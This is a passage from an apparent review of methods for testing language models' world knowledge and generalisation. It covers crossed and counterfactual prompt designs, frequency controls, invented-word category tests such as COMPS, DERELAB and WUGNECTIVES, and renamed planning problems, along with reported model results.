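[−1.0 − (−5.0)] − [−3.5 − (−4.5)] = 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0

Each bracket compares two foods after the same context, so the context term cancels. The target term contributes the same 2.5 to both brackets, so it cancels when we subtract. The remaining 3.0 is four times the interaction, and it would be the same even if "fish" were a thousand times as common as "cabbages".

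Many benchmarks instead report the percentage of right answers, which depends on which cells of the table they compare. If they compare the two foods after each context, the model gets one out of two right, because it rates fish as more likely than cabbages even for vegetarian cats. If they compare the two contexts for each food, it gets both right, because fish is more likely after "carnivores" (−1.0 against −3.5) and cabbages are more likely after "vegetarians" (−4.5 against −5.0). The second method tests whether the context moves the model's predictions in the right direction, but not whether it moves them far enough to change the answer.

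With the second method, a model that hasn't connected the contexts with the targets is guaranteed to score 50 percent, however common the words are. If there is no interaction between context and target, the context with the larger context term makes both foods more likely, so the model gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.

But what kind of connection is it? "Vegetarians" goes with "cabbages" in ordinary writing, and "carnivores" goes with "fish". Take a program that scores each food by its log frequency plus its PMI with the word for the diet. Its difference of differences is

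PMI(carnivores, fish) + PMI(vegetarians, cabbages) − PMI(carnivores, cabbages) − PMI(vegetarians, fish)

This will almost certainly be positive. Crossing cancels the effect of each word's frequency but not the association between words, so this program would pass without a theory of what a cat is.

### EWoK

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this design for everyday knowledge. It has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social relations to the properties of materials. In one example, Ali is facing a piano and then turns either left or right, and the two targets place the piano to Ali's right or to Ali's left. Someone who pictures the scene will see that the piano is on Ali's right after a left turn.

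EWoK compares the probabilities a model gives the same target after two different contexts. The model is right if the probability is higher after the context that makes the target plausible. Each item has two targets, so it provides two comparisons. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and gave the same items to people. All 20 models did worse than the people, by amounts that differed greatly between domains.

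On such items, a counting program that matches words would always put the piano on the wrong side, because "left" goes with "left" better than with "right". It would only be reliably correct on items where the plausible pairing is also the familiar one.

A program that only counts word associations could score close to chance overall even if a language model relied on the same associations and benefited from them on the items where they favored the right answer. An experimenter who compared only the overall scores would miss this, so it is worth checking whether the model and the counting program get the same items right.

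The newest work with EWoK mostly concerns small models, which researchers train on limited text to study how learning proceeds. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) includes EWoK in a comparison of models trained on 10 million and 37 million words, and *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracks EWoK scores during training. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) is the most informative of these studies because it gave a small French model both crossed and uncrossed tests.

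On the uncrossed test, which paired acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, the French model scored 34 percent, far below chance. The items were translated from an English test, and the translation introduced differences in word frequency. In one group, the acceptable sentence contained *médecin* (doctor) and the unacceptable one contained *chaise* (chair), a more frequent word. The model favoured the frequent word whether or not the sentence made sense. On EWoK the model scored between 49.9 and 51.0 percent, and extra Wikipedia text chosen for the purpose, dictionary definitions and retrieved passages in the prompt all failed to raise it above chance. Both results are what we would expect from a model that has learned which words are common and little else that the items require, because word frequency lowers its score on the uncrossed test and has no effect on its EWoK score.

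### Keeping the cue and changing the answer

Crossing does not remove the association between "vegetarians" and "cabbages". Li and colleagues dealt with it by keeping the sentence about vegetarian cats and adding "In reality" to the start of the next one: "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. In reality, families feed cats with". The right answer is now "fish". Because "vegetarians" is still about as close to the answer as before, a program that relies only on the association will still rate "cabbages" as more likely.

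They tested five models on 10,720 generated items of this kind, plus 128 from an earlier experiment on human readers. The table gives the percentage of the generated items on which each model favoured the "cabbages" answer. This percentage should be high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Model | If cats were vegetarians | Because cats are carnivores | If cats were vegetarians … In reality |
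|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 39.4 |

Every model favours cabbages more often for vegetarian cats than for carnivorous ones (first two columns), but in all except GPT-3, most of the difference comes from the word "vegetarians". MPNet, for example, favours cabbages four times as often for vegetarian cats, yet its rate falls by only about 9 points when the sentence is presented as being about reality (third column). GPT-3's rate falls by 43 points.

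Even GPT-3's success was inconsistent. On the human-reader items, it still favoured the wrong answer 56.2 percent of the time, down from 68.8 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that the generated items were easier because they put more distance between the cue and the answer. If so, GPT-3's success on those items reflects the fading influence of the "if" clause more than any recognition that the clause was irrelevant.

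Their third experiment removed the help that a model gets from knowing about cats. It replaced "cats" with "pets", which might eat either food, and compared "If the pets were vegetarians" with "Because the pets are vegetarians". Both continue with "In fact, people feed the pets with". The "if" version implies that the pets are not vegetarians, so fish is the better answer there. On the generated items, GPT-3 chose fish more often after "if" (47.6 percent) than after "because" (32.2 percent), as it should. But it chose fish 73.8 percent of the time without the first sentence, so mentioning vegetarians made fish less likely even when the sentence implied that the pets were not vegetarians.

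GPT-3, which favoured fish most strongly for ordinary cats, was also the best at switching to cabbages. Within each of the five models, stronger knowledge of the ordinary fact also tended to go with a stronger preference for the hypothetical answer. One might have expected firm knowledge to be harder to override. Li and colleagues suggest that facts common in the training text may also appear more often in its "if" sentences, which would give the model examples to copy.

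They raise a similar doubt about GPT-3's good result. The model may have learned a low-level rule about how words such as "if" and "because" strengthen or weaken the link between nearby words and later ones. The control can't rule this out, since "in reality" is itself a cue. But a rule like "after 'in reality', disregard what the 'if' clause supposed" is close to what the phrase means. GPT-3 didn't apply such a rule reliably, but if a model did, whatever the topic and however far apart the words, it would be odd to insist that the model didn't understand the phrase.

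All five models are long outdated, and a current chatbot would presumably find the cat sentences easy. The method is still useful. An experimenter can take any item that a model gets right, keep the word that might have prompted the answer, and alter something else so that the answer changes. (Altering the rules of a whole task, such as chess or arithmetic, is a bigger version of the same idea.)

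### How much frequency still matters

The likelihood of a sequence of words can affect how well a language model handles it, even when the task has nothing to do with likelihood. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with tasks that included decoding a simple cipher. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't matter. But GPT-4 succeeded 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

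Since that 2023 work, a newer test has varied frequency more systematically, though in grammar rather than knowledge of the world. An earlier benchmark of grammar, BLiMP (2020), has 67 types of item, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences like "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. These pairs aren't crossed, so their writers have to control for length and word frequency, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out.

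White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 types with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words, used in sentences such as "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman", each occur roughly once in every six million to sixty million words. White and Arase tested seven base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families.

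Rare words made the sentences much less probable but hardly changed which sentence in a pair was more probable. Between common and very rare words, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the least affected model (from 78.1 to 77.5 percent) and 2.6 points for the most affected (from 78.6 to 76.0). A model can give a sentence about enterprisers and gasmen a very low probability and still give the ungrammatical version a lower one.

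White and Arase also checked whether the models could have relied on familiar word combinations. They took pairs of related words from each sentence, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. In the original BLiMP, 9.3 percent of the pairs never occurred in the corpus, compared with 86.3 percent in the sentences with very rare words. Average accuracy was 79.7 percent on the original sentences and 76.0 percent on those with very rare words. The models' training text is much larger than this corpus and will contain some of the missing pairs, but if their grammar depended mainly on remembering which words go together, accuracy should have fallen much further.

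Although the average change was small, accuracy fell by 14 points on one type of item about passives, which includes pairs like "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". Choosing correctly requires knowing that people can readjust things but can't flounce them. This is a fact about two particular verbs, and a model may not have learned it if the verbs were rare in its training data. Items that depend on whether a rare noun refers to a man or a woman also became harder. Rare words did little harm, and sometimes helped, where the ending of a word shows the answer, as when a verb has to agree with its subject. On one agreement test with a distracting noun near the verb, accuracy rose by 9 points. White and Arase think that common words sometimes form familiar combinations that mislead the model, and that using rare words avoids this.

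People also do worse with rare words. Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs. On the types where the models had declined, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7 percent with common words to 87.7 percent with very rare ones. They also answered "cannot decide" about twice as often, increasingly because they didn't know a word. White and Arase then kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence. This reduced the models' decline on these types from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear pairs explain only part of the decline.

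If a model does worse on rare words than on common ones in other tests, that doesn't show that it lacks a theory. It may only lack a fact that it needs to apply the theory. A biologist who has never heard of a fossa, for example, can't say what its young will be like until someone explains that it is a mammal. Defining an invented string in the prompt is one way to supply the missing fact.

FreqBLiMP also shows that a model's score can depend on how it is tested. When White and Arase compared sentence probabilities in the instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 31B, it got 58.9 percent of the pairs right. When they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes", it got 88.3 percent right. The base version scored 77.4 percent with the first method and 81.1 percent with the second. Training a model to be a chatbot seems to make the probability of a bare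 sentence a poorer guide to what the model has learned. EWoK's scoring relies on such probabilities, so a chatbot's low score may partly reflect the scoring method.

### A program that only looks things up

An n-gram model is almost as simple as PMI, but unlike PMI it takes account of word order. It looks at the last *n* − 1 symbols, finds earlier places where the same symbols occurred, and predicts whatever followed. The program in the raccoon example that looked up what came after "still a" worked this way.

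Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, show how far such a program can get. They generated random artificial languages from machines with three states. Each machine reads the letters *a*, *b* and *c* one at a time, moves to a new state according to the letter, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on the state. With three states and only two outputs, the output doesn't always reveal which state the machine is in.

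In one task, the model sees a series of letters, each followed by the machine's output, and has to predict the last output. A simple machine might output 1 whenever the number of *a*'s so far is even, which gives

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The next symbol is 1, because this is the sixth *a*. A 5-gram model gets this right without counting. It finds the last four symbols, "1a0a", earlier in the string, where a 1 came next, and predicts 1.

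In the other task, the model is given 30 strings that belong to the language and has to complete a new one so that it belongs too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each task. "No explanation" means the prompt didn't describe the machine. The brute-force program tries every possible three-state machine and keeps those that fit the examples.

| Method | Completing a string | Predicting an output |
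|---|---|---|
| Random string, or the same output every time | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Best language model, no explanation | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| GPT-5, no explanation | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, best prompt that described the machine | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Brute force | 100.0 | 96.4 |

A 6-gram model scores 93.5 percent, although it can't represent the hidden machine's state. A high score on a task designed to have a hidden structure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has discovered that structure, and this applies to Qwen2.5-7B's 88.7 percent. Even always giving the same output is right more than two thirds of the time.

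The language models' scores in this comparison give no reason to credit them with more than n-grams, though they don't prove that the models were using n-grams. Gupta and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that language models cannot generalise to entirely new tasks of this kind, which is hard to accept given GPT-5's results. When GPT-5 was told that a three-state machine had produced the outputs and had room to reason in writing, it got 96.7 percent right, about the same as brute force. It did equally well when the prompt presented the same machine as a house with coloured rooms and portals between them. Without a description of the machine, it scored 83.6 percent whether or not it had room to reason.

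Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages because of the cost. The model dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better without the hint. GPT-5 seems to have lacked an idea of what kind of pattern to look for. Once the prompt supplied that idea, GPT-5 could use it on languages it had almost certainly never seen.

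## What is learned by defining an invented string as a category?

In a defined-string prompt, the experimenter says what category an invented string names and then asks something that the definition does not state. For example, if a prompt says that a blenk is a mammal, a reader can infer that a blenk breathes air, has a backbone and feeds its young on milk. A language model that draws the same conclusions can't be repeating a passage about blenks, because nobody has written one.

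### One question under four conditions

In this test, an experimenter chooses a string, states its category, asks a question whose answer follows from the category, and repeats the question under control conditions. Without the controls, a right answer would be weak evidence of a theory, because "mammal" and "milk" often appear together in writing.

The table gives invented probabilities that three imaginary systems answer "yes" to the question "Does a blenk feed its young on milk?" The first system applies the definition to the string. The second adds up the associations between "milk" and the other words in the prompt. The third uses whichever category word is nearest to the question.

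| Condition | Applies the definition | Adds up associations | Uses the nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word: the question is about "a mammal" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Defined string: "A blenk is a mammal." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Undefined string: no definition | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two strings: "A blenk is a mammal. A drusp is a reptile." | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The same two, swapped: "A blenk is a reptile. A drusp is a mammal." | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

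The familiar word tests whether a system has the fact at all. If the system didn't connect mammals with milk, we couldn't use a wrong answer about blenks to judge how it handles definitions. The small drop from the familiar word to the defined string (0.98 to 0.95 in the first column) comes from the added difficulty of going through an unfamiliar label, which a later section discusses.

The undefined string provides a baseline, because a system may tend to answer "yes" to everything, or "blenk" may happen to look like the name of something furry. Subtracting the baseline of 0.40 from 0.95 leaves 0.55 as the effect of the definition. But the other two systems show effects of 0.50 and 0.55, so this comparison can't tell the three apart, since any sentence containing "mammal" makes milk more likely, whether or not a blenk is a mammal.

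Swapping the definitions does tell them apart. Both prompts contain the same words and differ only in which string goes with which category:

effect of the swap = P(yes | blenk is a mammal, drusp is a reptile) − P(yes | blenk is a reptile, drusp is a mammal)

This comes to 0.89 for the system that applies the definition, 0 for the one that adds up associations, and −0.88 for the one that uses the nearest category. The crossed sentences about carnivorous and vegetarian cats cancelled the effect of how common each word was. The swap also cancels the effect of associations between words, because the same words appear both times.

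The order of the definitions also matters. If the experimenter always defined the drusp first, the nearest category would always be the blenk's own, so the third system would do about as well as the first. Averaged over both orders, the third system's effect is zero.

A system that passes has connected a string with a category and the category with a property. It may still have the property only as a stored sentence about mammals and milk. Better questions therefore lie further from the definition, such as what would happen to a newborn blenk whose mother died where there was only grass to eat. (How much meaning the string merely borrows from the word "mammal" is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

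### Category, description or examples

"A blenk is a mammal" lets a model use everything it has learned about mammals, so the experimenter can ask about almost anything. But the prompt now contains "mammal", a word with strong associations of its own.

A description such as "The blenk licked its pups clean and went back to the burrow" doesn't name the category "mammal", so a model has to infer what a blenk is before it can conclude anything else. A failure is then harder to interpret, because the model may have inferred the wrong kind of animal, or inferred the right kind and not used it.

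An invented string can also be defined with labelled examples instead of a description. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) uses the string "bnik" for a numerical concept. The prompt contains several answered questions about whether Alice has "bnik of the apples", followed by a new case for the model to answer. Examples can define a concept that no English word expresses, which leaves the model no familiar word to rely on. But a few examples usually fit several concepts.

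All three methods put the definition in the prompt. Researchers can instead teach a model an invented taxonomy through its training text, as a later section describes.

### Strings that still mean something

The best-known invented strings are poor choices for testing a language model because its training text may already include them. Jean Berko introduced "wug" in 1958 to study how children learn English grammar, and people have written about wugs ever since. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) point out in *COMPS* that illustrators usually draw the wug as a bird, which could affect a model's answer to whether a wug can fly.

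Researchers now mostly generate new strings by computer. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) uses a program called Wuggy, which preserves the syllable structure of real English words and how often one part usually follows another. Wuggy produced ten candidates for each of 63,975 real words. Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues (2024) used a similar generator in *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)*, then removed by hand any string that looked too much or too little like English.

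Even so, an invented string that resembles English words shares some of their letter patterns, and those patterns can carry meaning. In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on English words, sampled new strings from it, and discarded any that a web search found in use. They then gave GPT-3 each string and its part of speech as the start of a dictionary entry for the model to complete. GPT-3 defined "shoutze" as laughing through half-open teeth, "harbolemic" as tending to babble, and "calcanism" as the study of extrusions of lava.

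To find out whether these definitions were arbitrary, Malkin and colleagues showed people two strings with two definitions and asked which belonged to which. People chose GPT-3's pairing 70.7 percent of the time for invented nouns, 64.3 percent for adjectives and 59.8 percent for verbs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Endings explain part of this, since a word ending in "-ist" usually means a person and a word ending in "-ism" doesn't. But people still tended to choose GPT-3's pairing when there were no such obvious clues. The model's definitions evidently reflect associations with the letters alone that human readers roughly share.

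Resemblance to real words also affects grammar. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how GPT-J, an older model, formed new words from invented adjectives such as "pepulative". For the classes of adjective where English usage varies, a simple program that compared the string with similar real words and gave more weight to common ones best predicted GPT-J's behaviour. A program that applied rules was less accurate.

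Checking strings against an English dictionary isn't enough, because models learn from many languages. "Cokol" means nothing in English but is one letter away from *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon. When Michael Vitevitch asked ChatGPT to define some extinct words, it based three of its definitions on foreign words, according to the University of Kansas's *Researcher talks nonsense to ChatGPT to understand how it processes language*.

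*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is a test of reasoning about exceptions. The paper states that its generated strings have no prior meaning in any trained model, but one of its sample names for a kind of tool is "Atool", which contains the word "tool".

An experimenter can also invent a word without using letters. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers before doing anything else with it, and the experimenter can supply a list that corresponds to no token. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses such lists to study the choice between "a" and "an". For Llama 3.2, the sampled lists had an average cosine of 0.23 with the nearest real token, compared with 0.68 for the real words in the study. This method requires access to the inside of the model, so it can't be used through a chatbot.

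Letting each string stand for each category equally often is enough for most purposes. If "cokol" makes flying seem more likely, it will do so whether the prompt defines it as a robin or as a penguin, so comparing the two will largely cancel the effect. Misra and colleagues also repeated their experiments with randomly generated strings in place of ones like "wug" and "dax". The models preferred the same answer 80 percent of the time, and the overall results were similar.

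### Wugs, robins and penguins

Misra and colleagues built COMPS from a list of the properties of 521 everyday things. In the plain version, a model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". Another version, limited to animals, first defines an invented word. It compares "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same sentences using "penguin" instead of "robin".

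A program that had only associated "robin" with "fly" would pass both versions. So a further version defines a wug as a robin and a dax as a penguin, then compares the probability of "can fly" after "Therefore, a wug" and after "Therefore, a dax". Both animals now appear in both prompts, so the association no longer helps. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 models, where guessing would give 50 percent.

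| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real animals | 67.1 |
| One defined string | 68.9 |
| Two strings, the relevant one defined last | 59.2 |
| Two strings, the relevant one defined first | 47.2 |

Introducing one unfamiliar name did not hurt performance, but introducing a second did, especially when it came between the relevant definition and the conclusion. GPT-type models tended to assign the property to whichever string the prompt had defined last. Averaging the two orders cancels this effect and gives an accuracy of 53.2 percent, only slightly above chance.

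Larger models of this type did worse when the relevant definition came first. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, was right 23.8 percent of the time, even though Misra and colleagues counted only the items it had answered correctly for the real animals. GPT-3 also fell below chance in a smaller trial. A simple tendency to continue with the most recent subject would produce this pattern, and larger models may have learned that tendency more thoroughly.

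The good score with one string is suspect for another reason. Sometimes a model got the plain version wrong and gave "can fly" a higher probability for the penguin than for the robin. A model that consistently applied what it had learned, mistakes included, would also get the version with the string wrong. In these cases, the models got the string version right 41.3 percent of the time.

All 22 models date from 2022 or earlier, and none received instructions or examples of the task. Misra and colleagues did not test people on the two-string version, so we don't know how often they would mix up the wug and the dax.

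### Properties with exceptions

DERELAB offers a newer and harder test of whether models can keep invented categories apart. It generates conversations in which facts arrive one at a time. A conversation might begin by saying that tools are made of titanium, that a kitylu is a kind of tool, and that a deraw is a kind of kitylu. If the model is then asked whether a deraw is made of titanium, the correct answer is yes. The next message says that a kitylu is not made of titanium, so the answer becomes no. Another message might concern a different branch of the tool category, which should not change the answer. A separate program works out the correct answer after every message.

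Here the prompt supplies both the category and the property, so knowledge of real tools doesn't help. A model that does well can apply a general rule about inheritance and exceptions, but its success isn't evidence that it understands tools. Performance on COMPS, by contrast, depends on what a model has already learned about robins.

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions. GPT-5.1 correctly answered more than 90 percent of the easy inheritance questions and between 70 and 81 percent of the hard ones, which involve larger hierarchies. When a message concerned an irrelevant branch, the small Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer 36 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1 percent of the time. The tasks differ from those in COMPS, so the results aren't directly comparable, but these models seem to have largely overcome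 the difficulty of tracking which fact belongs to which string.

The models had more trouble giving up a conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues measured how much less accurate a model was on messages that overturned its current "yes" than on messages that supported it. In the table, "Inheritance" refers to conversations like the one about the deraw, and "General rules" refers to longer chains of statements about what objects of some kind are generally like.

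| Model | Inheritance (points) | General rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 30 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 7 | 1 |

On the chains of general rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 percent of the messages that should have changed its "yes". The cleanest evidence here comes from comparing two versions of Qwen3-32B, which are the same model and differ only in written reasoning. Reasoning almost eliminated the problem for Qwen3-32B, but evidently not for GPT-5-mini.

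GPT-5-mini correctly labeled the new fact as weakening the conclusion after 95.4 percent of the overturning messages, but its answer about the conclusion itself was right only 20.3 percent of the time. Sadhu and colleagues describe the general tendency as confirmation bias. That term may be too strong for GPT-5-mini, which kept its first answer to the end in only 2 percent of the cases where the correct answer changed. It usually changed its answer at some point, but perhaps too late, or to "unknown" when the scoring required "no".

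### Working out a category from a remark

COMPS and DERELAB state the category outright. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, tested whether models could infer it from words such as "because" and "although". If Lucy says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", then wugs must be leafy vegetables. Changing "love" to "hate" reverses the conclusion, and so does changing "because" to "although":

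| Are wugs leafy vegetables? | I love leafy vegetables | I hate leafy vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Because … I prefer wugs to daxes | Yes | No |
| Although … I prefer wugs to daxes | No | Yes |

Neither "love" nor "because" is enough by itself to determine the answer. A program that answered "yes" whenever it found "love" and "no" whenever it found "hate" would be right about every "because" sentence and wrong about every "although" sentence.

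Some of the full test's 8,880 prompts concern other relations. "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" implies that daxes are wugs, and other prompts test whether a model can tell if Wugfest started before Daxday. Brubaker and colleagues gave the prompts to 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On causal words like "because", 13 of the 17 scored at least five points above chance. On words like "although", all 17 were at chance overall, and they often fell below it when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. A model that relied on "love" and "hate" and ignored the connecting word would make errors of this kind, but Brubaker and colleagues did not test that explanation.

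One of the models had received extra training on written reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1. It scored above 75 percent on both types of causal sentence and 82 percent on the sentences about category membership, the best results in the study, but it too was at chance on "although". (The comparison isn't quite fair to the other models, which had to answer without writing anything first.)

For the questions about festivals, Brubaker and colleagues calculated how well a program would do by always naming the event that came first in the sentence. It would get 92.5 percent right for connecting words like "before" and "later", but only 56.4 percent for words like "after" and "once". A high score on the first group is therefore no evidence that a model has understood the connecting word.

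They also replaced the invented strings with real things, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Accuracy rose, generally more in larger models, whereas size had made no clear difference with invented strings. This suggests that, within this range of models, the larger ones had mostly gained knowledge of things like mangos, which the invented strings were meant to exclude.

The scoring may also treat the "although" sentences as more clear-cut than they are. Someone can say "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" without implying that Austin has no tall buildings. Brubaker and colleagues raise this problem and tried to avoid it by choosing properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being a mammal. The largest models of 2026 might do considerably better than these 17, because reasoning helped so much on the other sentences.

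### Invented words in grammar

Some questions about an invented string don't depend on its meaning. Mortensen and colleagues asked five models questions like "If I asked you to theord it, do I want you to theord it?" GPT-4 got nearly everything right, apart from one group of verb questions. Overall, the models did about as well with invented strings as with real words in the wrong grammatical role, such as "day" used as a verb, and somewhat worse than with real words in their normal role.

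Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. In their first experiment, the model has to work out what a thing is from four sentences about how somebody uses it. Jim rinses a glempkit under the tap, corks it and lifts it by the rim, so it must be a container. The fifth sentence says that he "sipped the glempkit", which makes sense if the word can stand for the contents, just as people drink "a bottle". The alternative story is about a substance called tropmir and ends with somebody chipping the tropmir as if it were a container.

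Two human judges found the glempkit kind of ending more natural in 94 percent of cases. Qwen3-32B preferred it in 85 percent and GPT-5.4 in 75 percent, while several smaller models were close to 50 percent. The larger models seem to have inferred from context what sort of thing each string named. However, the two endings also differ in their verbs, and "sipped" may simply be a more likely word than "chipped" in these stories. Comparing the endings without the preceding sentences would show how much of the preference comes from the verbs.

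The second experiment tested a restriction on "asleep", "afraid" and several other adjectives that begin with *a-*. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", even though "the sleeping cat" is fine. Bonial and colleagues replaced "asleep" with strings like "asneld" and "sleeping" with strings like "blelming". The table shows the percentage of cases in which people and models put the adjective before the noun.

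| | Real *a-* adjective | Other real adjective | Invented *a-* adjective | Other invented adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |

Both models follow the restriction with real adjectives. People also extend it, though more weakly, to adjectives they have never seen. GPT-4o-mini barely does this, and GPT-5.4 does the reverse. But when Bonial and colleagues asked models directly which class an invented adjective belonged to, the answers were almost always right. GPT-5.4 could classify "asneld" with "asleep", but this didn't affect which sentence it chose. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment in which people produced their own sentences, whereas the models picked one of two, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

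The third experiment tests a restriction that depends on a verb's meaning. English speakers say "sold her sister the document", but they usually say "hauled the document to her sister" rather than "hauled her sister the document". Context sentences made the invented verb "blesp" mean something like selling and "brulm" something like hauling. GPT-5.4 chose sentences like "blesped her sister the document" 32.5 percent of the time and sentences like "brulmed her sister the document" 20 percent of the time, a difference of 12.5 points, compared with 22.5 points for real verbs. GPT-4o-mini's difference was 22.5 points for invented verbs and 30 points for real ones. Most of the other models showed little or no difference for the invented verbs, although all of them could identify which verbs meant what.

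Bonial and colleagues suggest that models extend a pattern more easily when the meaning of the words explains it. Meaning doesn't explain why people avoid "the asleep cat". A learner can discover the restriction only by noticing that people never say it, and next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people did write.

### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a prompt says that Alice having 8 of 12 apples is bnik, but having 3 of 12 is not. "Bnik" could mean more than half, at least five, or an even number. A model that chose the wrong one of these wouldn't have made a mistake, since both examples fit all three. Adding that 5 of 6 is bnik rules out an even number, and adding that 6 of 20 is not bnik rules out at least five. These examples are invented, but they follow the format of the study.

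Each concept in the study has a formula in basic logic and arithmetic, and several models did better on concepts with shorter formulas. People show a similar preference for simplicity. The models may be searching for the simplest rule that fits, or they may be matching "bnik" to a familiar word. Matching would also improve results on number concepts with short formulas, because English often already has a word for them, such as "most" or "all".

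Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, removed the ambiguity and asked models to state the concept as well as apply it. Each case has several attributes rated low, medium or high, and the hidden concept depends on only a few of them. It might require one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. Four models, all released by early 2025, received 100 or 200 labelled cases. Liu and colleagues checked that only one concept fitted all the cases.

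The models often labelled new cases accurately but did poorly at stating the full concept. Their statements tended to include attributes that had no effect and to allow levels that the concept excluded. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which was much stricter for stated concepts. The models labelled 32 new cases for each concept, whereas a stated concept had to give the right label for every possible case, or for every case in a sample of up to 4,096 if there were too many to check. A rule that mislabels 2 percent of cases would still get all 32 random cases right about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52).

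Telling the models which attributes mattered and which levels counted helped considerably, but adding a plausible wrong level undid much of the benefit. Asking for written reasoning didn't reliably help, but training did. Liu and colleagues trained a model both to label cases and to state concepts of the type "at least two of these three conditions", and it also got better at stating concepts that joined conditions with "and" or "or". The training may have taught it to find the concept, or only to put into words what it already used to label cases.

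## What happens when a known problem is renamed or its rules are changed?

An experimenter can take a problem that a model already solves and either rename it, which replaces the words but keeps the structure, or keep the words and change a rule. A model that has learned how the problem works should handle both changes, but one that relies on familiar wording or a familiar answer should struggle, and will make different mistakes after each change.

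### One problem, altered twice

In this example, a robot hand can hold one block at a time. The red block sits on the blue block, the yellow block stands alone on the tabletop, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. The table shows a solution to this problem, to a renamed version, and to a version with an extra rule.

| Step | Original | Renamed | Extra rule: red may not touch the table |
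|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Zorp j4 from x9 | Unstack red from blue |
| 2 | Put red down | Mib j4 | Stack red on yellow |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Tace x9 | Pick up blue |
| 4 | Stack blue on red | Quen x9 on j4 | Stack blue on red |

The prompt for the renamed version would explain the new names through the rules, for example that you can only mib something you have just zorped or taced. The old solution then carries over word for word. If *r* stands for the renaming,

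solution(*r*(problem)) = *r*(solution(problem))

so an experimenter can translate the model's answer back into the old words and check it as before. The model no longer benefits from the fact that "put down" often follows "unstack" in ordinary writing. A stored solution about red and blue blocks doesn't help either, unless the model sees through the disguise.

With the extra rule, all the words are familiar, but the usual solution now fails at step 2. (The new solution was also legal under the old rules, so the experimenter would need to check that the model normally uses the table.)

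Addition is a cleaner example because each sum has one right answer. In ordinary base 10, 36 + 48 = 84. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and we carry nines instead of tens. Six plus eight is fourteen, which is one nine and five left over, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 85. A model that answers 84 has probably ignored the base, and one that answers 75 has probably forgotten to carry.

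A wrong answer to a renamed problem is usually harder to interpret. The model may have depended on the old words, or it may have mixed up new names such as j4 and x9.

### Mystery Blocksworld, then and now

Blocksworld, the puzzle of rearranging blocks into stacks, is a traditional exercise for planning programs. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) turned it into a test for language models. They described the blocks and the rules in plain English, gave one solved example, and asked for a plan, which a program then checked. They wanted formal problems because a model could solve common-sense ones either by planning or by retrieving what people have written about similar situations.

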